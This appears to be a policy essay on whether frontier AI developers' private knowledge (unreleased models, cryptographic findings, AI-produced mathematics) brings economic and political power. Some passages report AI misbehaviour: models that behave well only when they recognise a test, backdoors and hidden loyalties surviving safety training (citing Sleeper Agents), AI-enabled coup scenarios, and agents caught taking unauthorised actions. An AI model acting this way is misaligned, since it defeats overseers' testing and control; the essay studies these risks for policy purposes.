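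Outsiders can only partly check the scores that developers report for their own models. They can often repeat the test on a released model, but they can't see what the developer left out. A developer could fix this with little extra work by registering the tests and the number of attempts with an outside body before testing, then publishing every result. An independent group would then repeat a few of the tests with questions the developer had never seen.

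Outsiders can't currently check claims about unreleased models or the pace of internal research. They have to rely on Anthropic's account and METR's judgement, and the August reports show why METR's judgement was useful. A second team with the same access could test METR's conclusion, and so could outsiders if the redacted measures were released once they are out of date.

Forecasts offer another way to check a developer's claims. Anthropic gave METR its predictions of a future model's results. METR could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of these predictions now, and Anthropic could release them when the model comes out. Anyone could then confirm that nobody had altered them and see how accurate they were. If Anthropic's private understanding of its own progress is as good as METR's report implies, its predictions should be more accurate than those of outsiders who have only public data.

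Measuring how much of the speedup comes from AI would require an experiment. Anthropic could pick some research projects at random, deny them its newest models for a few weeks and compare their results with those of other projects. Becker and colleagues used a similar design to study programmers. But a company racing its rivals would be reluctant to slow its own staff, and few projects are similar enough to compare. Even Anthropic could remain unsure of AI's share, so disclosure alone might not reveal it to outsiders.

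Some safety claims cannot be directly verified by anyone. In the August risk report, Anthropic argues, partly from its experience with earlier models, that undetected severe misalignment is very unlikely to be widespread in its models' behaviour. It lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would look safe to Anthropic, METR and the public. Releasing all the records would let more people look for signs of this behaviour, but would not prove that it was absent. Better evidence would come from planting a hidden flaw in a model and seeing whether evaluators who did not know about it could find it. If they usually could, their failure to find a flaw in an unaltered model would be stronger evidence that it had none.

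## Whether private knowledge brings lasting economic power

Frontier developers hold findings that outsiders can't use. Such a finding brings economic power only if the developer can earn money from it. That power lasts only if the finding keeps earning money after rivals catch up, or if the developer has by then used it to gain something harder to copy, such as patents, data centres or customers who would find it costly to leave.

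### Four ways to make a finding pay

The quickest way to profit from private knowledge is to trade on it. Someone who learns early that a new battery material works can, without making batteries, buy shares in the company that mines the ingredients and sell those shares after the announcement.

Using private knowledge to build a product takes longer than profiting from it directly, but can earn more. A developer that finds a way to halve the cost of running its models can undercut its rivals, or keep its prices the same and make more profit. Customers who have built their software around its models may stay even after a rival finds the same method.

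A developer can also use a private model to make further discoveries. OpenAI began training an internal model on 28 August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, by 21 September, 24 days later, that model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and more than 100 other long-standing open problems. If some of a model's findings help to build a better model, a developer can use each lead to gain the next.

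A developer can charge for access to a model while keeping the model and the methods behind it private, and it can choose its customers. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to release its Astra model broadly but to limit its strongest cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers at first. OpenAI had a safety reason, since it said the model had reached a "critical" threshold, but a security firm among those testers would still get a better tool than competitors without that access.

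### Profit that adds nothing

Economists used to worry mainly that private companies do too little research, because others copy the results. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, described an opposing incentive to do too much. He distinguished discovery, which uncovers something that would otherwise stay hidden, from foreknowledge, which means learning early what everyone will learn in time, such as next year's weather. Foreknowledge can make its holder rich without adding to society's wealth.

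In his example, each person in a community has 100 units of corn now and will have 200 units next year if the weather is good or 80 if it is bad. People can trade claims on next year's corn before they know the weather. A claim to one unit in good weather costs 0.3 units of today's corn, and a claim to one unit in bad weather costs 0.5.

Suppose one person secretly learns that the weather will be good. That person's 80 bad-weather claims are worthless, but nobody else knows this, so the insider can:

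1. Sell the 80 bad-weather claims for 80 × 0.5 = 40 units of today's corn.
2. Spend the 40 units on 40 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 133.3 more good-weather claims.
3. Collect 333.3 units next year instead of 200.

The fields produce no more corn than before. The insider's extra 133.3 units come from neighbours who sold without knowing what the insider knew. If a forecaster had told everyone at once, prices would have changed immediately and each person would have ended up with 200 units. Hirshleifer concludes that the community should pay nothing for such a forecast.

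This changes if people can use the forecast to prepare for the right weather. Public news then helps everyone, but private news still may not, even when its holder could use it productively. In Hirshleifer's example, a person can give up one unit of corn today to get either 25 more units in good weather or 24 more in bad weather. At the old prices of 0.3 per unit in good weather and 0.5 in bad weather, preparing for good weather is worth 25 × 0.3 = 7.5 and preparing for bad weather is worth 24 × 0.5 = 12. An insider who knows the weather will be good therefore still prepares for bad weather, and sells the resulting claims to someone who doesn't know.

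The insider can do even better by putting all their wealth into good-weather claims and then announcing the news. The price of those claims rises from 0.3 to 0.5, which raises the insider's wealth from 200 to 333.3. A trader therefore wants secrecy only until the trade is made, so trading gives a company little reason to keep a finding private for long.

Discoveries can add something new, but the discoverer can also profit from the price changes they cause. Hirshleifer's example is Eli Whitney, who patented the cotton gin in 1794 and spent years trying, mostly without success, to enforce the patent. Whitney could instead have bought land suited to cotton before its price rose. Hirshleifer also lists obstacles to such speculation: speculators may have little money, other events can move the price, and buyers of a secret can't easily tell whether the seller really has one. Lack of money is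 much less of an obstacle for a company that can raise billions of dollars. Buyers can also more easily verify a finding that the company can demonstrate without revealing its method, such as a way to forge digital signatures.

### What a secret is worth

The other routes to profit depend on how long the holder stays ahead. A simple formula for the value of a secret is

value = r / (h + d)

where r is the monthly profit from the secret, h is the chance each month that someone else rediscovers it, and d is the monthly discount rate, which makes later profits count for less. The formula assumes that rediscovery ends the profit.

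Suppose r is $10 million, h is 0.1 and d is 0.01. The first month's profit, paid at the end of the month, is worth 10 ÷ 1.01 ≈ $9.9 million today. The second month's profit arrives only if nobody rediscovers the secret during the first month, so it is worth 10 × 0.9 ÷ 1.01² ≈ $8.8 million. The values for all months add up to 10 ÷ 0.11, or about $91 million. If h is 0.5, the total is about $20 million. If nobody could ever rediscover the secret, the total would be $1 billion.

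These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured h for AI-generated findings. They still show why the number of capable rivals matters. If five rivals each have an independent 10% chance of finding the secret in a given month, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%. The secret is then worth about $24 million instead of $91 million.

But a company with a strong private model may have a new secret ready when it loses the old one. If p is the chance that it has a replacement of equal value, the formula becomes

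value = r / (d + h(1 − p))

When h is 0.5, each secret lasts two months on average. If p is 0.9, the stream of secrets is worth about $167 million, more than eight times as much as one secret alone. Short leads can therefore add up to a lasting advantage if the same company keeps getting the next one.

### A published attack and a withheld one

HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. It was designed to withstand quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a much better attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. For the smallest version, the attack cut the estimated work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained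 impractical to attack.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July, with a paper and demonstration code. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, PostQuantum.com reported. Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that anyone can check the result by running the code and seeing whether it recovers keys.

In December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in cryptography that people use now. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, notes that neither the companies nor the government has said whether the findings break the still unnamed standards or only weaken the assumptions behind them. For a week, people online speculated about the findings, including that banks and much of the internet would be vulnerable within days or weeks.

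| | HAWK attack | December weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the cryptography | None, since HAWK was only a candidate | Protects parts of the internet today |
| Who found it | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
| Who heard before the public | HAWK's designers, the US government and industry partners | The US government |
| What the public got | Papers and working code | Advice to move to newer standards |
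| Cost of the discovery | About $100,000 | Undisclosed |

Neither finding looks like a good way to earn money lawfully. Nobody used HAWK, so an attack on it had almost no commercial value beyond publicity. Breaking cryptography in use could be worth a fortune to a thief, but a company can't openly sell stolen messages. In the formula, r is therefore small for both. Yet the December findings could do enormous harm, so a secret's danger can be a poor guide to how much economic power it brings.

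The December findings give the two companies that hold them a head start on repairs. They know which systems need attention first, while a bank has to treat all its older cryptography as suspect. Both companies are moving their own systems to the newer standards by the first half of 2027, and Anthropic says its critical systems will finish earlier. The advantage disappears once everyone has switched.

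Trading is the more obvious way to make money. Bitcoin uses elliptic-curve mathematics to prove that an owner authorised a payment, and the companies have not said whether their findings affect it. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that bitcoin rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 around the time of the joint statement, then lost the gain by mid-afternoon. Someone who knew the wording in advance could have made about $320,000 by buying $10 million of bitcoin at the lower price and selling at the peak. Neither Johnson nor The Rupture Brief suggests that anyone did. US law generally lets a company trade commodities on its own research, though employees who trade on their employer's secrets may break the law. Such a profit would come from what Hirshleifer calls foreknowledge, since it would take money from whoever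 sold the bitcoin and would not repair any system.

The December findings also suggest that others can rediscover what a developer keeps private. Two companies found the weaknesses separately in "recent months", and they warn in their statement that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research. The HAWK attack is similar evidence, because the researcher who directed it was not an expert in that branch of cryptography. Anybody with a comparable model and $100,000 might have found it.

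Both cases may still make rediscovery look faster than it is, because a discovery that one company makes alone and keeps secret never enters the public record. Anthropic and OpenAI are also withholding exact discovery dates, so no one else can tell how long either company held the weaknesses before the other found them. Both companies stayed silent, so the secrecy continued after rediscovery, contrary to the formula's assumption.

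### Mathematicians without the best models

Mathematics is one field where people compete with others who have a better private model. Theorems earn little money directly, but being the first to prove one matters for jobs and grants, and new mathematics sometimes leads to valuable algorithms.

The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), an independent group working with OpenAI, drew on more than 600 replies from mathematicians for its recommendations. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), AGMAI asks developers to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. If they continue, it asks them to release significant results as soon as possible and to publish the prompts, the time taken, the estimated cost and the number of comparable problems the model failed to solve.

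OpenAI released more than 700 files on 6 October, 15 days after announcing that its internal model had solved over 100 problems. The next day, the Association for Human Mathematics called the release "a demonstration of power" (AHM, 2026). Later that month OpenAI tried another approach, asking outside experts to act as "shepherds" who would organise groups to understand new results and advise on their release (OpenAI, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*). AGMAI objected to a further delay, arguing that OpenAI had finished the formal proof it was waiting for and had no scientific reason to hold the result back (quoted on a social network for mathematicians by theHigherGeometer, 2026).

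A two-week delay does little harm to the study of fluids, but it can do more harm to a young researcher who spends those weeks, or has already spent three years, on a problem that a company has privately solved.

It is also hard to tell from mathematics how quickly outsiders rediscover private findings. *OpenAI is turning math into a pay-to-win game* (Cutts, 2026) reports that a mathematician posted a result closely related to the Navier–Stokes problem hours before OpenAI announced its solution. The mathematician also implied that OpenAI may have based its solution on that work. If it did, the two results were not independent, and the case doesn't show that outsiders can keep up.

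Hammersley (2026), in *Frontier models, transparency and trust*, says that only a few researchers, many of them inside AI companies, have access to the best models and to the tools and computing power needed to get the most from them. Access also varies widely among academics. Alice Barbora Tumpach, a senior researcher affiliated with Lille University, had no professional AI account when writing Proofs and Prompts' *What AI can do for math* (2026). Tumpach proposes that every mathematics paper state what resources its author had.

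The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which mathematicians published in June 2026, holds that understanding a proof should in principle require no proprietary knowledge or equipment. A published proof can meet that standard even if only a private model could have found it, so the standard protects people who read mathematics better than those who compete to produce it.

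AI could also make mathematics more equal. An anonymous American mathematician argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Could AI Help Mathematics Escape the Meritocracy Trap?* (2026) that opportunities in the field were already deeply unequal, and that AI offers a chance to challenge this. For example, a chatbot might give someone far from a leading department help that once required a well-connected supervisor.

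Whether private knowledge brings lasting economic power depends partly on the price of access. In July, OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) said that the benefits of frontier AI should not be concentrated in a few companies, and offered free access to 100,000 researchers. The first wave of applications was for up to 65,000 places, and OpenAI filled the first 10,000 by lottery. In November, OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists* raised the total to as many as 200,000. The grants are a serious effort to narrow the gap between rich and poor universities, but they don't reduce OpenAI's own lead over academics because they cover ChatGPT Plus, not the company's unreleased models.

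### Private models for drug discovery

A new drug can earn billions of dollars, so medicine is a better test of economic power than mathematics. Hammersley notes that Anthropic has launched a drug discovery programme, but it focuses on "neglected" diseases, where profits are usually small. Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that shares a parent company with Google, is a clearer case.

Isomorphic and Google DeepMind published AlphaFold 3 in May 2024. The model predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including possible drugs. The paper described the method but came without the code, and outsiders could use the model only through a restricted website. Other groups then built their own versions from the description. Chai-1 appeared that September, with a free web version that drug companies could use commercially. Boltz-1 followed in November, with code that was also free for commercial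 use. Both teams reported accuracy close to AlphaFold 3's. DeepMind released the AlphaFold 3 code in November too, but only for non-commercial work. Rival drug companies therefore waited only about four months for a comparable tool.

In February 2026 Isomorphic announced a newer system, which it said was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test. This time its technical report gave results but few details of the method. Rivals have much less to copy, so how long they take to match it will show how much of their earlier catching up depended on publication.

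A better model does not yet mean a working drug, so Isomorphic's customers have tied most of what they might pay to results. The company's January 2024 agreements with the drug makers Eli Lilly and Novartis brought in $82.5 million at the start and promised up to about $2.9 billion more if the work reached agreed milestones. Only the initial payment, less than 3% of the possible total, was certain. The rest depends largely on laboratory work and on trials in patients, which take years however quickly the model runs.

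Patents are the clearest way for a brief secret to become lasting economic power. A company that identifies a promising molecule a few months before its rivals can file first and get exclusive rights that usually run for 20 years from the filing date. Publication then gives rivals the same knowledge, but the company keeps its exclusive rights.

A patent gives a company power over only the invention it covers. Rivals can look for a different molecule that treats the same disease, and US law still requires a human inventor. Chesterman and Loy add that AI could give poorer institutions abilities that only elite laboratories used to have, which would bring more competitors into the search. A company would need to be the first to patent treatments for many diseases before its patents raised the larger worry about concentrated power.

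### The case that leads are short

Sceptics can argue that private knowledge spreads when staff change employers, as well as through independent rediscovery. California, where many AI companies have their headquarters, generally does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Trade secret law forbids departing engineers from taking documents, but they can still remember which experiments failed.

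Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also limit what a leader can keep to itself. The best are Chinese, and Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the strongest American models by about seven months on average since 2023. Once an open model is as capable as the private model that made a discovery, anyone with enough computing power can make the same discovery if they think to look for it.

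The seven-month estimate may understate the lead, because it compares released models and developers have stronger ones in private. The gap in capability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. If a leader improves twice as fast as before, as METR estimated for Anthropic, a rival that stays seven months behind has twice as much progress to make up.

Checking a finding takes time too. Mythos Preview took about a week to discover an improved attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, but Anthropic says two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident it was right. A company would be unwise to stake much money on a discovery before it can trust it, and a rival may make the same discovery in the meantime.

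The slow spread of technology through the economy also makes it harder to turn private knowledge into lasting economic power. American factories did not get half their mechanical power from electricity until about four decades after the first electric power stations opened, partly because owners had to redesign the buildings. If AI-generated findings also require new equipment, training or permits, most of the profit may come after the findings are no longer secret.

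Suppose the $10 million a month starts only after a year of preparation. If h is 0.1, the secret has a 28% chance of lasting the year, and its value today under the formula falls from $91 million to about $23 million. If h is 0.5, it has almost no chance of lasting that long, and its value falls from $20 million to about $4,000.

Some private findings can be profitable even if wider adoption is slow. A trader can act on one within minutes, and a developer can use a better training method in its own next model. The sceptics probably have the stronger argument about single findings, most of which look hard to keep secret and harder to sell. They have much less evidence about a company that uses each private model to build the next.

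### How to measure the lead

Anthropic gave METR the internal release dates and scores of its unreleased models. If other developers did the same, researchers could measure how many months open-weight models take to match each one. A growing delay would be a clear sign of a growing lead. Researchers should also report the gap in benchmark points, since the delay could shrink while the leader pulled further ahead in ability.

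They could estimate h from a register of findings. Each developer would deposit a sealed, dated description of every important finding with an outside body, including those it meant to keep private. The estimate would be

h = number of rediscoveries ÷ total months that holders had findings to themselves

If developers held 40 findings alone for a combined 200 months and others rediscovered 20 of them, h would be 20 ÷ 200 = 0.1 per month. Counting the findings that nobody has rediscovered avoids the bias in the public record, which includes cases like the December announcement but leaves out cases that nobody announced. A falling h would mean that secrets were lasting longer.

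The register would also show how often the company that made one discovery in a field made the next. If one developer made the next discovery more often than its share of computing power would suggest, its private knowledge might be helping it discover more. If its success rate matched that share, computing power would be the more likely explanation.

Prices would help show whether a developer's technical lead was worth anything. If the developer could still charge ten times the price of an open-weight model of equal ability, secrecy about its model's abilities could not explain the difference, but customers finding it difficult or expensive to switch might. If it had to cut its prices within weeks of each open release, its lead would be earning it little, however impressive its unreleased models were.

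## Whether private knowledge brings political power

The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found have little lawful commercial value, but the US government heard about them before any bank did. A company has political power when it can change what governments decide or stop them from acting against it. Private knowledge could give a company that power if lawmakers have only the evidence the company selects, if the company can choose which government to tell first, or if its tests define what counts as safe. A government that knows the secrets could also gain power and use it against its critics and rivals.

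### A committee asks for the full report

On 27 November 2026 Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's report on how much AI is speeding up the company's research. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Byrne was willing to see the missing material in another form and also wanted to know the basis for each redaction.

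Three days later Byrne raised the redactions with the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who had just proposed four principles for AI: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and using AI for good. In the exchange, published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham said the principles drew on conversations with the leading companies, including Anthropic, and with the UK AI Security Institute and other leaders.

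Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused Byrne's request on 4 December. White gave one general reason for all the redactions, that the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, and conceded that withholding it makes METR's work hard to verify. White also called the findings serious and pointed Byrne to an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed principles for AI safety legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Anthropic was therefore recommending this limit to lawmakers while withholding much of the evidence on how fast its own AI development was moving.

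Byrne replied to White the same day, asking for the report in confidence by 11 December. As of 5 December, that deadline had not passed. White had objected only to helping rivals, and showing the report privately to MPs need not do that. Anthropic may fear a leak, since the committee has eleven members as well as staff, and parliamentary privilege means an MP cannot be sued for reading out a secret in the Commons. A supervised reading room would reduce the risk, though an MP could still repeat what they had read.

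Because of the refusal, MPs know METR's conclusions but few of its reasons. For example, they can't examine why METR expects no bottleneck to slow Anthropic down, which matters in deciding whether a law is urgent.

MPs have other sources. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes how they heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees on 13 October and then put that evidence to representatives of four companies. The AI Security Institute also warned Burnham in a letter of 29 November that companies' use of AI to build their next models was speeding up development. But getting information from a public body can be slow too. During an earlier inquiry into AI and work, Byrne's committee, then called the Business and Trade Committee, complained that it had waited almost two months for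 the institute to respond to a meeting request.

A company can also gain knowledge of government by hiring people with experience of it. In September the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) questioned Matt Clifford's appointment to a global lobbying role with Anthropic. Clifford had advised the prime minister on AI and planned to keep chairing ARIA, a public body that funds research. The committee asked what would stop commercially valuable information from passing between the two jobs. It did not allege that any had, but a company that knows what a government plans to fund has an advantage over competitors that don't.

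This is good evidence that lawmakers depend partly on what companies choose to show them. It is weaker evidence of political power, because nobody has shown that lawmakers would have decided differently with the missing pages, and Byrne's committee called for new laws without having them.

### Which government sees a model first

In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model, Mythos 5.1, to the UK AI Security Institute. Ruberry (2026) reported in Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that the decision raised fears in Britain that Washington alone would review frontier AI. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, comparable American organisations got access, and the Financial Times described Anthropic's decision as the first time a developer had kept a major model from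 the institute before launch.

*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Politico report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. Before that report, a company appeared to have chosen between governments. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. The stated aim was to secure American systems before foreign partners saw the models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) linked the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September.

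An administration official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, the policy probably explains what happened to Mythos 5.1, though Anthropic did not say so. But the British government said OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its release that same month. Either the policy had exceptions or OpenAI had more freedom than the official suggested.

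The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reports that the White House had dropped the request by 11 October. In an answer to MPs on 3 December, published as UK Parliament's *USA: Anthropic* (2026), a Foreign Office minister said that the institute still tests the most capable models before deployment. The minister didn't say whether the institute gets all of these models, or how long after the Americans it gets them.

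The government that sees a model first can repair its own systems and advise its own companies while others wait. Britain's access was unequal for at least part of the autumn. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) notes that Britain has no legal power to demand access. Computer Weekly reported that MPs were already worried in 2024 that the institute could not get some developers' models.

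The evidence points to the power of the US government at least as much as to the power of the companies. None of these reports shows a developer offering early access in return for a favour, such as lighter regulation or a contract. They do show that a country without leading developers can lose access because of decisions made elsewhere. After earlier American restrictions, Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access 'at a whim'* (2026) reported a July warning from MPs that British scientists could lose access to key technologies "at a whim".

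### Who decides what counts as safe

Suppose a regulator approves any model that scores at least 80 out of 100 on a weighted average of two tests. One measures how reliably a model refuses to help build weapons, and the other measures how well it behaves when it works unattended.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to help with weapons | 95 | 75 |
| Behaving well unattended | 60 | 85 |
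| Average with 80% of the weight on weapons | 88 | 77 |
| Average with 40% of the weight on weapons | 74 | 81 |

Only Model A passes if weapons get most of the weight, and only Model B passes if they get less. The individual scores are accurate either way, so whoever sets the weights decides which company can sell its model.

Better measurement would not fix this. Esposito and Zhang write a test score as

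s = q + ξ + ε/B

where q is the model's true quality, ξ is a systematic bias in the test, ε is random error, and B is the test's validity, meaning how well its questions tell models apart. Raising B shrinks the random error but leaves the bias alone. A government could therefore run a large and careful test that gave precise but misleading scores, because the test left out a serious danger.

Their model also suggests that test-making will become concentrated. The cost of writing a useful question rises faster and faster as AI models improve, and a private test-maker collects only part of the value of a good test to society, so it invests too little. Frontier developers have more money and more reason to write tests for their own models. If nobody else pays for alternatives, regulators may end up using the developers' tests for lack of anything better.

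Developers already decide much of what counts as safe. Anthropic wrote the threshold for dangerous acceleration in its safety policy and chose the baseline for measuring it. Developers also choose the conditions of their published tests. Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, said in September that these tests may not represent how companies use their models. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports Chan's concern that models inside the companies often run without safeguards or much safety testing. A model that passes a test with its safeguards on might behave differently for staff who can turn them off.

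In August, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, criticised the White House for deciding not to publish its updated framework for voluntary testing of frontier models. Citing an Axios report, it objected that the public would not learn which companies the framework covers, what the criteria are, who gets early access or how the evaluators reach their conclusions. Without this information, outsiders could not tell whether a model passed because it was safe, because the evaluators were careless or because its developer had allies in the administration.

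The Cato Institute accepts that details useful to attackers should stay secret, but sees no reason to hide basic definitions and criteria. Hidden criteria also favour companies already invited to take the test, because they learn what the evaluators look for, while a new competitor can't prepare for a test it has never seen.

Developers and the White House decide much of what gets tested. There is less evidence that a developer has used that power to gain lasting control over the law. Public bodies can write rival standards, and the British government says the AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards before the G20 summit in Miami.

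### When the government shares the secrets

A government that examines unreleased models learns what they can do, and may also influence who gets to use them. In July two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the US administration had begun to dictate which companies could use the latest models. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) also quotes a White House official who denied this and said companies decide when and how widely to release their models. But the administration had blocked Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June over "national security concerns", and restored access after weeks of negotiation.

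An administration that controlled who could use an AI model and see its findings could misuse that control without passing any law. It could let friendly companies use a model that finds software flaws, and make a newspaper that criticized it wait for access while attackers looked for the same flaws. It could also learn of a weakness in a messaging app and use it to read an opponent's messages before anyone fixed the weakness. Outsiders would find either abuse hard to prove, because the government could say that explaining its decision would endanger national security.

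None of the reports on the American restrictions describes such an abuse. They show the means and some of the secrecy it would require, but not a political target. Blocking a model could have been a reasonable response to a real danger, and secrecy would hide that reason just as it might hide favouritism.

A government that learns a company's secrets can use them against the company as well as in its favor. The administration used what it had learned from Anthropic partly against the company when it blocked Anthropic's models, and Anthropic lost foreign customers for a time. A developer that wanted to keep its political influence might prefer a government that knew less.

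### How a small group could seize power

People who plan to seize a state have always needed other people's help. A general needs soldiers to follow orders, and a president who wants to cancel an election needs police and officials to enforce the decision. Any of them can refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 paper from the research group Forethought, that AI could remove this protection by doing those people's work.

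They worry about three dangers. The first is AI systems that obey a single leader, such as a head of state who replaces officials with them. The second, which the AI 2040 plan also warns about, is hidden loyalties. Later models could inherit a loyalty to a plotter from the older models that helped build them, and if the army then adopted those later models, the plotter would have AI soldiers loyal to no one else. The third is that a few people have sole use of systems far better than anyone else's at hacking, designing weapons and planning strategy.

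*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), published by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, examines models that companies use internally before releasing them, or never release. A company that used each model to help make the next could build up capabilities that no government knew about. Because the public usually learns what a model can do when it is released, a company that kept its best models to itself could gain enough power to threaten democratic institutions before anyone thought to respond.

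Parts of this have happened. Gioino reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged running models without some of their usual safeguards during tests in which the models attacked other companies. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told that it was 2024. This hidden behaviour survived standard safety training. A plotter could use the same technique to plant loyalty to a person, though the researchers planted only a trigger.

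| Step | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Developers use strong models that outsiders don't have | Observed | OpenAI's unreleased model solved more than 100 open mathematical problems |
| Some internal models run without safeguards | Observed during tests | Admissions by OpenAI and Anthropic |
| AI greatly speeds up a developer's research | Partly observed | METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has doubled, with AI's share uncertain |
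| A hidden loyalty survives safety training | Partly observed | Planted triggers in experiments, but no known loyalty to a person |
| One developer gets far ahead of everyone | Conjecture | Two companies found the cryptographic weaknesses separately |
| AI replaces the people a coup needs | Conjecture | None |
| A small group takes control of a state | Conjecture | None |

Nobody has observed the hardest steps from private knowledge to political power. A company with much better software still has no army, and governments can cut off its electricity or arrest its staff. Forethought responds that the plotters might include the people who command the army and police. A head of state starts with far more power than a chief executive, so a government with secret access to a developer's best models may be more dangerous than the developer acting alone.

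Whether private knowledge brings political power depends largely on how quickly a developer's lead could grow. Over ten years, rivals could catch up and legislators could act, but if the lead grew in six months, a parliamentary inquiry might not finish in time. METR's public estimate makes a short timetable easier to believe, but a developer that doubles its pace may not widen its lead, since its rivals may be speeding up too.

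This scenario also calls for different evidence from what Byrne requested. Someone worried about a coup would want to know who can instruct a developer's internal models, whether anyone can switch off record-keeping, and whether the models would refuse to help break the law. Developers could show most of this to an inspector without revealing how they train a model, so fear of helping rivals is a poor reason to keep it private.

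### What states can do about it

Anthropic refused an earlier request for the report, and Byrne's letter of 4 December was also a request. The refusal does not show that a state can't obtain the report, because British parliamentary committees can order people to produce documents. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) sets out that committee's power to require evidence, and Byrne's committee has a similar power under the rules of the Commons.

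Parliament's power to demand documents has worked against a large American company before. In November 2018 a House of Commons committee investigating Facebook learned that Ted Kramer, the head of an American software company, was in London with internal Facebook papers that had been obtained in a lawsuit and sealed by a California court. The committee ordered Kramer to hand them over and published about 250 pages in December. It could not compel Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who had declined to appear and stayed outside the UK.

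Enforcement is weak even inside Britain. In April 2019 the Commons formally admonished Dominic Cummings, who had run the campaign to leave the European Union, for refusing to give evidence. He became the prime minister's chief adviser that July. Byrne's committee could order White, who works for Anthropic in Britain, to produce the full report, but White may not have it, and the company could keep it in California.

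The US Congress has more power over American developers. Its committees can issue subpoenas, legal orders to testify or hand over documents, and wilfully defying one is a crime. But the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and it answers to the president. An administration that knew a developer's secrets and wanted to keep them hidden could decline to prosecute. Congress could still go to court itself to enforce the subpoena, but that can take years.

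States can also hire people who understand what companies tell them. Stan reports that Bloomberg describes the UK AI Security Institute as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body. In April its testers found that a preview of Claude Mythos was the first model to finish their simulated attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. In August they caught OpenAI and Anthropic agents taking unauthorised actions in the laboratory. A government with such a team doesn't have to accept a developer's account of a model it can test. The institute still can't order a company to change its plans, and it learns less about models that companies keep to themselves.

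The companies have also volunteered a good deal of alarming evidence, which they would be unlikely to do if they were trying to keep governments ignorant. Anthropic gave METR access, and White told Byrne that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark joined Chan and others in writing a September paper warning that AI could soon speed up its own development.

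Criticism can also change a company's behaviour without a legal order. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic changed course in June after critics objected that it was quietly downgrading certain requests to Fable 5. But critics can object only to what they know about. From voluntary warnings, lawmakers also learn about the dangers a company is willing to discuss, and perhaps the remedies it prefers. SCL reported that in 2024 a House of Lords committee warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over its regulators.

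The counterargument is strong against the claim that states can no longer control developers. It is weaker for Britain than for the United States, and weaker still if the government that could compel disclosure benefits from the secrecy.

### Evidence that would settle the matter

Anthropic's answer to Byrne will show whether its objection was really to publication. If it lets MPs read the report in confidence, the committee could ask a technical adviser to list the recommendations that the public version supports, then read the redacted passages and record what changes. A large change would show that the redactions had affected policy, while no change would mean MPs had less to fear from them than Byrne thinks. If Anthropic refuses again, the committee could issue a formal order, which would test the limits of Parliament's power.

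Researchers need dated records to find out who decides which governments get models and findings first. Each developer could record when it offered a model or an important finding to each government, and whether another government had asked it to wait. A delay that began with a White House request would suggest that the US government made the decision, while the company would be the more likely source if it gave early access to governments that were considering lighter rules and made the others wait.

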